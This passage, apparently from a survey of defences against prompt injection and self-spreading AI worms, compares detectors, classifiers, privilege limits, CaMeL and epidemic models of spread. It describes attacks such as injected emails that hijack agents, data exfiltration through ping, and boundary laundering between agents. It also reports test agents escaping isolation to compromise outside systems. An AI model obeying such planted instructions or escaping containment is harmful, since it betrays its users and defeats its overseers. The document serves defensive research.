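Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, compared Llama Guard 3-8B with a detector of their own. Theirs turns each text into an embedding, after some training that pulls harmful texts together and pushes harmless ones away. It then sorts the examples of each class into clusters and keeps the centre of each cluster as a prototype. For a new text it finds the distance $d_h$ to the nearest harmful prototype and the distance $d_b$ to the nearest harmless one, and computes the score

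$$\frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}}$$

where $T$ sets how sharply the score changes with distance. A text that lies closer to the harmful examples gets a higher score.

On four public test sets, this detector beat Llama Guard by between 0.173 and 0.310 in ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). The comparison favoured the detector, because Qiu and Li tuned it on examples from each test set's source and used Llama Guard as released. The results still suggest that a filter tuned on an operator's own traffic may do much better than one used as released. The detector also judged conversations more accurately when it saw the user's whole history than when it saw only the latest message, which matters if an attacker spreads a request over several emails.

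Besides blocking messages, the guard model designed by Xu and colleagues writes a short risk report on each message it lets through, and the software puts this report ahead of the message in the main model's context. A fast version reads the message once, while a slower version runs as an agent that calls tools to gather evidence before it decides. Both lowered the attack success rate on two collections of harmful requests under five types of jailbreak, and the slower version did better when the harmful intent was disguised or scattered through a long text.

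Warning the model about a suspicious line in a stranger's message would suit an email assistant, since the message could still reach the user. But Xu and colleagues tested requests for harmful content, so it is a guess that the warning would also work for injected instructions. The main model would have to heed the warning, so the defence would still depend partly on training.

### Constitutional Classifiers

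Anthropic has published some of the most detailed measurements of filters around a commercial model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output to stop people from extracting instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main concern was universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field.

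The constitution is a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. Anthropic turns the list into a filter in four steps.

1. A model that has had no training in refusal writes questions for each category, and answers to them.
2. Software produces variations on these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
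3. A model writes further attacks from descriptions of jailbreak techniques.
4. Anthropic trains the classifiers on all of this, together with a large pool of harmless text.

To cover a new threat, the developer edits the list and repeats the steps. This takes more time than adding a rule by hand but far less time than retraining the main model.

After every token, the output classifier updates a score estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the software cuts the answer off. A chatbot can therefore show its answer while the model is still writing. Checking is easier for an email assistant, which can hold the whole draft until the check has finished.

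Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A software fault made one report appear to succeed by letting participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

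The early version also refused a great many harmless requests. A later one, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts it had not been trained on, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. This version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the stricter early version, whereas Anthropic evaluated the later one with automated attacks.

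Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then attacked the 2025 design and found two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through a long harmless text, or get the model to answer in disguised language that looked innocent to anyone who had not seen the question. These tricks made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% correct to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Because the drop varied, a better attack might reduce capability less.

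Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its question. They also tried two classifiers in sequence. The first uses little computing power and screens everything, and the second is better but sees only what the first flags, about a tenth of the total. A false alarm from the first classifier then uses some computing time but doesn't block anyone. Paid testers attacked each system with eight questions about weapons. The table shows how many attacks got detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

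| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | The starting point |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | About 50% more |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier |

The counts are small. At the old system's rate, testers would have found about four serious attacks in 226,000 attempts on average, and they would have found two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The result for the two classifiers in sequence is based on more attempts, but experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks against that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

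### Detectors that read the model's own state

The final system in Cunningham and colleagues adds a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's activations. These are the numbers that the model computes inside itself as it processes each token. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe computes

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where training sets $W$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. During training the software averages the scores of neighbouring tokens before applying $\sigma$, so that a single odd token cannot make a whole answer look harmful. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

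One probe screens all traffic, and a second probe, combined with a separate classifier, examines whatever the first flags. The system uses one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. Anthropic ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

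Probes partly answer the objection that a small filter misses messages only the larger model can decode, because they read the larger model's internal state after it has decoded them. An attacker who knows about a probe can still look for text that gets past it. Probes also require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an interface can't build one and has to rely on the developer to do so.

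When a model's internals are inaccessible, its output probabilities may still be available. Candogan and colleagues found that a model answering an ordinary question usually gives high probability to one or two candidates for the first token, while after a jailbreak the probability tends to spread over more candidates. Their detector takes the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions in the answer, and a small classifier uses the resulting 250 numbers to label the input. The method needs one pass through the model and no second model.

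Candogan and colleagues tested it on Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT models up to GPT-4o mini, all now old. The signal probably reflects a conflict between the request and the model's training to refuse. If so, a payload that requests something the model would normally do would produce little signal. Researchers are still developing detectors that examine the model's internals, and Qiu and Li cite SIREN and RCS, both from 2026.

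All of these figures cover only a question and its answer. An agent also makes plans, calls tools and writes to its memory, and a check on the final answer covers none of these steps. Mia and colleagues tested a range of defences against nine jailbreaks and found cases in which the final answer was safe but the planning, memory or tool use behind it was not. An infected assistant could likewise save the payload to its notes and then send its user a clean reply.

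*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* adds that a series of harmless-looking steps can cause harm that no check on a single step would catch. Operators can respond by checking every tool call and every write to memory, but then they have to run the check many times per task. Mia and colleagues used two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the defences performed so differently on the two that the results may not carry over to larger models.

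### Comparing what goes in with what comes out

Any worm that spreads through the text a model writes has to copy itself into that text, but none of these filters checks for copying. Cohen and colleagues built one that does, called the Virtual Donkey. It can detect these worms because the payload leaves the model in the same form in which it entered.

When the assistant has written a draft, the software compares it with every email in the context, using three scores that researchers devised for judging machine translations and summaries. BLEU counts the runs of words that two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR matches single words, including some variants. For a context $D$ and a draft $o$, the detector keeps the highest value of each score,

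$$x = \Big(\max_{d \in D} \mathrm{BLEU}(d,o),\; \max_{d \in D} \mathrm{ROUGE\text{-}L}(d,o),\; \max_{d \in D} \mathrm{METEOR}(d,o)\Big)$$

and a logistic regression turns the three numbers into a probability, $\sigma(b + w^\top x)$. If the probability is high, the user gets a warning and decides whether to send the draft. The check needs no extra call to a language model, so it is quick and cheap.

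Cohen and colleagues generated 5,000 drafts with the worm in the context and 5,000 without it, trained the detector on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. It caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean drafts. The test was easy in one respect, because it used the same payload as the training data.

Harder tests gave mixed results. With 20 jailbreaks it had not seen, the detector caught 98.8% of the worms and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless drafts. With a different set of emails from Hillary Clinton's time as Secretary of State, it caught 93.6% and wrongly flagged 12.3%. To catch every worm in that set, it would have had to flag 86.4% of the harmless drafts. The tests did not include adaptive attacks.

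Xiao tested DonkeyRail, the public version of this detector, and checked whether copied payloads still worked, whereas Cohen and colleagues had counted copied text. Three email agents passed messages along a chain. The payload instructed each agent to do a sum with a ticket number from its own new email and to pass the procedure on. A draft counted as infectious only if the next two agents both did the sum with their own numbers, which they could not do by copying an earlier answer.

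Of 72 payloads tried on GPT-6 Luna, 19 produced infectious drafts, and the detector missed 8 of them. One that it missed resembled its source so little that the detector put the chance of a worm at about 1%, yet both later agents obeyed it. (GPT-6.1 Sol produced no infectious drafts, so its runs give no information about detection.)

The detector also raised false alarms on a few kinds of task. Xiao had each model write 192 legitimate replies, split evenly between four tasks. The table gives the results for Luna.

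| Task the user asked for | Replies flagged, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge a message | 0 |
| Paraphrase a record | 2 |
| Quote a record word for word | 37 |
| Reuse a template in full | 31 |

It flagged every reply that completed the quotation or reused the whole template, including all 96 of the quotation and template replies from Sol, which did these tasks more reliably. This happened because the three scores measure how much two texts resemble each other, and a faithful quotation resembles its source as closely as a copied payload does. The scores don't account for whether the user permitted the quotation.

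Raising the threshold didn't help. Xiao set it so high that the detector flagged none of a separate batch of legitimate replies. On new templates it still flagged 15 of Luna's 192 replies and caught only 1 of the 19 infectious drafts. In the early run, Xiao also tried removing quoted and specially marked passages before scoring. The detector then missed every infectious draft it had caught before, and the 128 false alarms remained.

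Half of Xiao's legitimate tasks involved copying, which is surely more than in most people's mail, so the share of false alarms can't be used as an estimate for a real mailbox. Xiao also tested only one kind of payload and placed every message directly in the next agent's context. The detector did well on short acknowledgements, and it may be useful for agents that rarely have a reason to repeat what they read. For an email assistant, an operator could leave quoting to the email program and treat any copying by the model as suspicious, but the email program would then carry the payload to the next person.

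Part of the gap between the two sets of results comes from how the developers labelled their data. In the stored test data for DonkeyRail, a reply was labelled infected if and only if it contained a fixed role-play phrase from the original payload. On those labels the detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.998. In Xiao's experiments, none of Luna's outputs contained the phrase, not even those that spread. When Xiao pooled the two runs and compared infectious drafts with legitimate replies, the ROC-AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

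### Labels on messages between agents

In a system of several agents, the software knows which agent wrote each message and can pass that information on. Lee and Tiwari tried this with LLM tagging, in which the software puts the sending agent's name in front of each message. The name gives the receiving model information it needs to judge whether an instruction has any authority. Tagging is not strictly validation, since every message still goes through.

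Tagging alone lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. Lee and Tiwari combined it with defences that other researchers had designed for injections in documents.

| Defence | Alone | With tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Marking: a special symbol sets agents' text apart from the user's | 76% of attacks succeeded | None succeeded |
| Instruction defence: the prompt warns the model not to let anything change the user's instructions | Not effective enough | 3% succeeded |
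| Sandwiching: the user's instructions appear before and after the other agent's text | Nearly all succeeded | 16% succeeded |

Marking stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari made a small change to the payload's formatting, which raised the attack success rate to 76%. This makes the 0% success rate against marking combined with tagging look less reliable. Lee and Tiwari wrote their payloads by hand and tested only GPT models, and they warn that payloads generated by a program might get past the tags.

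The combinations may work because a label identifies who is speaking, while an instruction defence tells the model what to do about it. Neither is much use if the model doesn't reliably follow such rules, so how useful a label is depends on the training described by the first view. A label also protects an agent only if an attacker can't write one, as the forged administrator message to OpenAI's vending machine agent showed. The software therefore has to attach the labels itself and strip out any that arrive inside a message.

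### Rapid response

Filters will miss some new attacks, so *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) proposes concentrating on how quickly a defender can recover.

1. The operator finds one or a few examples of a new jailbreak that got through.
2. A language model writes many variations on them, which Peng and colleagues call proliferation.
3. The operator trains the input classifier on these variations, along with harmless messages.
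4. The updated classifier goes into service, while the main model stays as it was.

Given one example of each attack strategy, the best method tested cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks less like the examples by a factor of more than 15. A developer with a constitution can do something similar by adding a category to it and generating new training data.

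This defence is close to ideal against a worm that copies itself, because the worm sends roughly the same text to every agent and the first few infections supply the examples needed to protect the rest. Someone who wants one forbidden answer, by contrast, can write a new jailbreak for each attempt. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can prepare many different payloads. Models may also reword a payload as they pass it on. The generated variations are meant to cover such changes, but Peng and colleagues studied ordinary jailbreaks and did not test a payload that had passed through several agents.

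How much this achieves depends on how soon the updated filter arrives. The later version of the Morris II paper estimates that each infected client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. If none of those were already infected, the total would grow from one client to 21 after the first round, 421 after the second and 8,421 after the third. A filter updated within hours would catch the worm in its first round, but after a week at least several hundred clients would already be infected.

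The operator can then run the new filter over stored mail and delete the copies it finds, so that later searches don't retrieve them. But someone has to notice the first infections, and a payload that only adds a polite quotation to each reply may not prompt complaints. Rapid response will also often come too late for agents that talk to one another constantly, like those in Lee and Tiwari's simulated town.

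## The view that infected agents should be expected and their powers limited

Some security researchers assume that a few payloads will get past any training and any filter, so they would put most of the effort into limiting what an infected agent can do. Ordinary software would restrict which tools an agent can use, whom it can write to and what it can save. Training and filtering would still make infections rarer, but the safety of the service would not depend on them.

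OpenAI, which has invested heavily in training, accepts the premise, writing in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely to go away completely. The post describes an attack, found by OpenAI's own automated attacker, that planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the browser agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. On this view, an agent asked for an out-of-office reply did not need the power to email the chief executive.

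David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why prompt injection may be a permanent problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component whose privileges an outsider may always be able to misuse. He recommends deterministic safeguards, which are rules in ordinary code that constrain what the system does. If a service can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may be a poor use for a language model.

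### Controls borrowed from customer service

*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) compares prompt injection to the social engineering of staff. Outside researchers reported one attack in 2025 that used an ordinary-looking email about a company restructuring. The email claimed that the assistant had permission to submit an employee's details to an outside system, and it worked half the time in testing with one particular user request. According to OpenAI, filters on incoming text usually miss attacks this well developed, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

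Companies face this problem with customer service workers, who can issue refunds and will sometimes believe a customer who lies. Besides training the workers, a company can have its software cap the refunds that any one customer receives. The cap holds even when a customer has fooled the worker. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the agent's position would have, and to build those.

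OpenAI looks for pairs of sources and sinks in ChatGPT. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a web page, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. An attack needs both, so the developer can put a control at the sink. OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether a link would carry information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks them to confirm, or blocks the link and tells the agent to try something else.

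Safe Url guards against data theft, but a worm only has to get its text to another agent, and an email reply can carry it without any link. The important sink is therefore the outgoing message. OpenAI designs its browser agent to ask before it sends an email or completes a purchase. An operator who finds that too intrusive could set a limit like the refund cap, so that the agent can reply freely to one known correspondent but needs approval to write to 20 people. That would stop a payload that mails itself to a whole address book. It would do little against Morris II, which spread one reply at a time in drafts that the users themselves sent.

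### Least privilege and protected files

The general principle is least privilege, which gives each component only the permissions its task requires. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, want developers to treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. A reference monitor, software outside the model, checks each request against a written policy and refuses whatever the policy forbids.

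The monitor has to cover every route by which data can leave. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds, without approval. An attacker could make the agent read secret keys and hide them in the address that `ping` looked up.

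David C relays a rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the operator would let that stranger do, so an attacker would gain almost nothing by taking it over with a payload in the email.

Persistent files need separate protection because a payload saved there returns in every session. *AgentWorm* tests OpenClaw's built-in controls with four models, using a worm that writes itself into the agent's main instruction file. The table shows how often each stage of the infection succeeded.

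| Control | Payload saved in the file | Payload's task carried out | Payload passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Shell commands restricted or blocked | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Blocking shell commands made the infected agents look harmless, but they kept spreading the payload. The sandbox worked because it runs the agent's tools in a sealed container and then discards the container, so changes never reach the real instruction file, whatever the model does. Written warnings in the agent's instructions were much less effective, and even the most specific set lowered the worm's overall success rate only from 65% to 37%.

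The sandbox also discards changes that the user wanted to keep, unless the operator makes exceptions. It protects only the file, so an agent can still spread a payload by copying a message straight into its reply.

### Separating the reader from the actor

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, splits the agent in two so that the model that plans the work never reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

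1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, such as a client's name from an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This second model has no tools and can only return a value.
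4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in an email can change a value, but it can't add a step to the program. If the user asked for a summary to go to one colleague, no email can make the agent write to anyone else. However, each policy checks only one call at a time, so the policies don't naturally express rules about the whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the complete plan before it runs, which can reject a plan that lacks a required approval.

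CaMeL is less complete as a defence against worms. If the plan is to summarise an email and send the summary on, a payload in the email might get the quarantined model to copy it into the summary. CaMeL's agent would then send the payload to the next agent while still following its plan.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, demonstrated a similar failure among three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked the first agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The second agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. Both agents kept to their plans, but the first included the summary in the text of its request to the third. The third agent's privileged model treated the request as coming from its user and added the email to its own plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary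 laundering. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents with an untrusted data source is vulnerable to it for some user requests.

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model can't see the variables. Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without either defence, which helps the case for training, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

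Multi-CaMeL works in a hierarchy where each agent has one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave systems whose agents talk as equals or share a memory to future work. Those systems include assistants at different companies that exchange email.

### Stored text that re-enters later sessions

A payload may enter a file in one session and influence the agent in another. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, argue that ordinary permissions handle this badly, because the agent needs to read and write files anyway. In one agent framework, disabling messages stopped the worm from spreading but let it persist, and disabling file writes did the reverse. Disabling both stopped the worm and also prevented normal work. Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, blocks a sequence of events:

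$$\mathrm{save}(f,t_1),\quad \mathrm{load}(f,t_2),\quad \mathrm{act}(t_3) \qquad \text{with } t_1 < t_2 < t_3$$

Text under an attacker's influence enters a file $f$ at time $t_1$, the software loads that file into the model's context at $t_2$, and the agent takes a high-risk action at $t_3$. High-risk actions include sending messages, running commands and changing files that load automatically. RTW-A has four parts:

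- **Re-entry rule.** The software marks a file as tainted if it holds outside text, or if the model wrote it after reading outside text. It won't load a tainted file into the context while the agent can take high-risk actions. Ordinary programs can still process the file.
- **Sealed configuration.** The agent can't change the files that define its identity and rules. An administrator updates them separately.
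- **Typed memory.** New notes go into a holding area. The software moves a note into trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from a permitted source and stays within limits on scope, authority and lifetime. An instruction in free prose fails the format check.
- **Reduced powers.** Once the model has read an email or other outside text, the software denies high-risk actions or requires approval for them. The restriction lasts until the software resets the context or something other than the model clears it.

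Zha and Wang prove that no attacker-controlled content can complete the sequence, however many agents or files it passes through. If the content comes back from a file, the re-entry rule stops the software from loading it. If it arrives from outside for the first time, the agent can read it but can't then take a high-risk action.

The proof assumes that the software intercepts every risky action and every attempt to load a file into the context. Taint labels must also persist between sessions and stay with a file when it is renamed, the system must start from a state known to be clean, and the model must never clear its own labels. Everything that a contaminated model writes counts as tainted. Under these conditions, the theorem follows almost directly from the rules, and the hard part is building software that meets the assumptions. Zha and Wang acknowledge that an agent with unmanaged access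 to the file system would need further enforcement from the operating system or a container.

The proof assumes that the software denies high-risk actions after outside text arrives, but the design also lets a person approve them. Once someone approves a reply that contains the payload, the guarantee no longer holds. Zha and Wang tested the defence on one of their three frameworks and report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work, but they give no success rates or measurements of delay.

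### Objections and replies

These limits remove some of the abilities people want agents for. An email assistant reads strangers' messages all day, so under RTW-A it would soon need approval for every reply. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, David C mentioned one proposal whose author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Running CaMeL on each agent also lowered the success rate on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Most of the failures came from tasks in which the agent discovers a necessary step only after reading some data, when its plan is already fixed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more favourable, describing CaMeL's performance on an earlier benchmark as comparable to an unprotected agent's.

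Supporters can reply that the loss is shrinking, since it was 13.4 points for the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested. Training can also make some limits less intrusive. OpenAI says that most of the attempts it knows of to steal information through ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, so Safe Url rarely has to step in. People probably read a warning more carefully if they seldom see one.

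The second objection is that the limits depend on every operator to apply them. AgentWorm examined 82 OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub. None enabled the sandbox and only three restricted commands, although 51 controlled who could connect to the agent. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals before switching to a weaker setting. Public files are an imperfect sample, and few came from active deployments. Still, the figures support the first view's point that trained resistance needs nothing from the operator.

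Better defaults are the natural solution. OpenClaw already includes the sandbox, so its maintainers could turn it on for new installations. David C points out that SQL injection became rare in websites only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and he fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection. A company that runs its own service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, can impose the limits on every user at once.

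A third objection is that capable agents will break out. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI used a shared service for downloading software to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated and to reach the internet. They went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had disabled some of the models' own safeguards for the tests. Christodorescu and colleagues reply that the containment was incomplete, because no monitor checked the requests that the shared service made for the agents. This supports limiting agents' powers in principle, but if OpenAI missed such a route, a small company running an email assistant could easily miss one too.

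Developers who favour training or filters also use these limits. OpenAI, which built GPT-Red, asks for confirmation and runs some ChatGPT features in a sandbox. Anthropic, which developed Constitutional Classifiers, gives Claude Code permission rules, an optional sandbox and a model that assesses proposed actions. Even an agent with strict limits may pass a payload on in an ordinary reply. If the recipient's operator has set no limits, whether the worm spreads further depends on the recipient's training and any filter in front of it.

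## How far transmission must fall before a spread dies out

An imperfect defence can stop a spreading jailbreak if each infected agent infects, on average, fewer than one other before it loses the payload. Epidemiologists use the same rule for diseases. Supporters of safety training or input validation therefore need to show only that their measure brings transmission below this threshold. How much it must block depends on how often agents contact one another and how long they hold a payload.

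### The model in Agent Smith

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) worked out when a spread dies out in a population of chatting agents. Each agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images as well as text, and kept its last three chats and an album of up to ten images. In each round, the software paired the agents at random and had one question the other. The questioner picked the image from its album that best matched its plan for the conversation and sent it with a question. The answerer replied and added the image to its own album, dropping the oldest image if the album was full.

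The payload was an image that Gu and colleagues had altered with an optimisation program. The changes made an agent's search rank it above every other image and made the model produce a fixed harmful sentence when given it.

Images travel only from questioner to answerer, so only questioners can infect. An agent counts as infected here if it holds the payload, and $c$ is the share of infected agents. Gu and colleagues call an agent infected only if it also produces the harmful sentence, but the spread depends on holding the image. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean answerer, and the recovery rate $\gamma$ is the chance that an infected agent loses the payload in one round.

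With $N$ agents there are $N/2$ pairs. In a share $c(1-c)$ of them the questioner is infected and the answerer is clean, and a fraction $\beta$ of those produce a new infection. As a share of all agents, that makes $\beta c(1-c)/2$ new infections per round. Over the same round a share $\gamma c$ recovers, so

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

The infected share stops changing when the two terms are equal. Dividing both by $c$ gives $\beta(1-c)/2 = \gamma$, and so

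$$c^* = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}$$

The infected share stays above zero in the long run only if $\beta > 2\gamma$. Otherwise it falls to zero, whatever it was at the start.

The condition is easier to grasp for a single infected agent in a clean population. It asks the question in half of the rounds, infects its partner with probability $\beta$ when it does, and keeps the payload for $1/\gamma$ rounds on average. The number of agents it infects is therefore

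$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{2\gamma}$$

which epidemiologists call the reproduction number. The spread dies out if $R_0$ is one or less.

Above the threshold, the time a jailbreak takes to reach a given share of agents grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If every contact transmits it and no agent recovers, reaching that share of a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than reaching the same share of a million.

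Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents, and nearly all of them were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing power, they started with the jailbreak image in 1,024 albums instead of one. By their formula, starting from a single agent would have added at least 14 rounds. In smaller runs, with 256 and 1,024 agents, a single album was enough.

The simulated curves matched the equation, which is good evidence for the mathematics but poor evidence about how high $\beta$ is today, because LLaVA-1.5 is an old model and Gu and colleagues optimised the image against the model itself. When they tried written instructions instead, as text or inside an image, no agent in the same system became infected. They pointed out that any defence achieving $\beta \le 2\gamma$ provably ends the spread, but said that how to build a practical one was still an open question.

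### What a partial defence achieves

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, so half of the possible transmissions succeed and an agent keeps the payload for ten rounds on average. The table applies the formulas to several defences. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Defence | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $R_0$ | Infected share settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 60% |
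| One layer blocks half of transmissions | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 20% |
| One layer blocks 60% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two layers each block half, and fail independently | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Two layers each block half, and miss the same payloads | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Agents lose the payload 2.5 times as fast | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| One layer blocks half, and agents lose the payload twice as fast | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0 |

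A layer that blocks 60% of transmissions would score poorly on a benchmark, but it ends this spread. The two rows with double layers show why the kind of second layer matters. A trained model and a guard model that both learned from the same collection of known attacks will probably miss many of the same payloads, in which case the second adds little. A check that works differently, such as a limit on how many people the agent may write to, is more likely to fail at different times.

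A defence may also protect only some of the agents. If the protection is complete, 60% of agents need it, because each infected agent then infects an average of one other agent instead of 2.5. If the defence stops only 80% of incoming payloads, 75% of agents need it. If it stops less than 60%, even protecting every agent would not stop the spread. A developer whose model runs fewer than 60% of the agents could not end this worm alone, however good its training, if the payload also works on other developers' models.

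When $\gamma$ is zero, any $\beta$ above zero eventually infects every agent, but lowering $\beta$ still slows the spread. Starting from one agent in a thousand, half the population is infected after about 28 rounds if $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 1,380 rounds if $\beta$ is 0.01. In the second case, an operator could write, test and release a new filter long before most agents had received the payload.

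The equation describes averages over a large population, but chance matters when only a few agents are infected. With no defence in the example above, a payload that starts in one agent has a one in three chance of disappearing on its own, because that agent may lose it before passing it on. If the attacker starts with ten agents, that chance falls to about one in 59,000.

Below the threshold there is still some harm. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, apply epidemic mathematics to agents that start misbehaving without any attacker and then influence others. Their formula for the average size of an outbreak reduces, when all agents are alike, to

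$$\frac{1}{1 - R_0}$$

counting the first agent. With $R_0$ at 0.625 that makes fewer than three agents, and at 0.95 it makes 20. An attacker who emails a payload to thousands of assistants directly could therefore do a lot of damage without ever crossing the threshold.

### Which defences change which rate

Safety training and input validation both lower $\beta$ by making an agent less likely to take up a payload it receives. Checking outgoing messages also lowers $\beta$, while clearing an agent's memory raises $\gamma$. Rapid response lowers $\beta$ and raises $\gamma$ if the operator also runs the updated filter over stored mail. Limiting an agent's powers can reduce the number of messages it sends while infected, which this model fixes at one every two rounds.

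$R_0$ is the ratio $\beta/\gamma$, so halving $\beta$ lowers it as much as doubling $\gamma$. Which is easier depends on the system's starting rates. At Morris II's estimated rate of one new client per five emails, an infected assistant that sends 20 emails a day would infect about four others daily, so operators would have to clean each infected client within six hours on average to end the spread. If training cut the rate at which the model copied the payload by 90%, operators would have two and a half days to clean each one.

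*AgentWorm* projects the worm's spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each in contact with five others per cycle. The worm's measured success rate was 40% to 84%, depending on the language model. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, 95% to 97% of all agents would end up infected, compared with 37% to 58% if they cleaned half. The worm died out only when operators cleaned half the infected agents and each agent had a single contact per cycle. The paper concludes that cleaning alone can't contain the worm and therefore recommends the sandbox.

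That conclusion holds for the success rates in the projection, but a defender can lower those too. In the same equations, if each infected agent contacts five agents per cycle and operators clean half the infected agents each cycle, the worm dies out once its success rate falls to 20%. If operators clean only 5%, the success rate has to fall to about 1%. The fewer infected agents operators clean each cycle, the closer to perfect their filter has to be.

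The projection is still rough. Like the Morris II figure, its success rate counts an infection only if the payload also carried out its malicious task, so real transmission could be higher. But *AgentWorm* acknowledges that it could also be lower on real channels, where messages from people and other agents would dilute the payload and human observers might step in.

Cleaning also has to reach every infected agent, including those infected by other agents. In the *INFA-Guard* (2026) experiments, harmful information kept spreading after defenders had found and repaired the agents that the attacker originally controlled.

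### Defences that raise the recovery rate

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers the first serious answer to Gu and colleagues' open question. It considers a defender who controls only a few agents in a large system, and so can't install a filter everywhere. Its solution is a harmless image that spreads the same way as the payload and displaces it.

1. Each of the defender's agents asks a language model whether its own recent answers look malicious.
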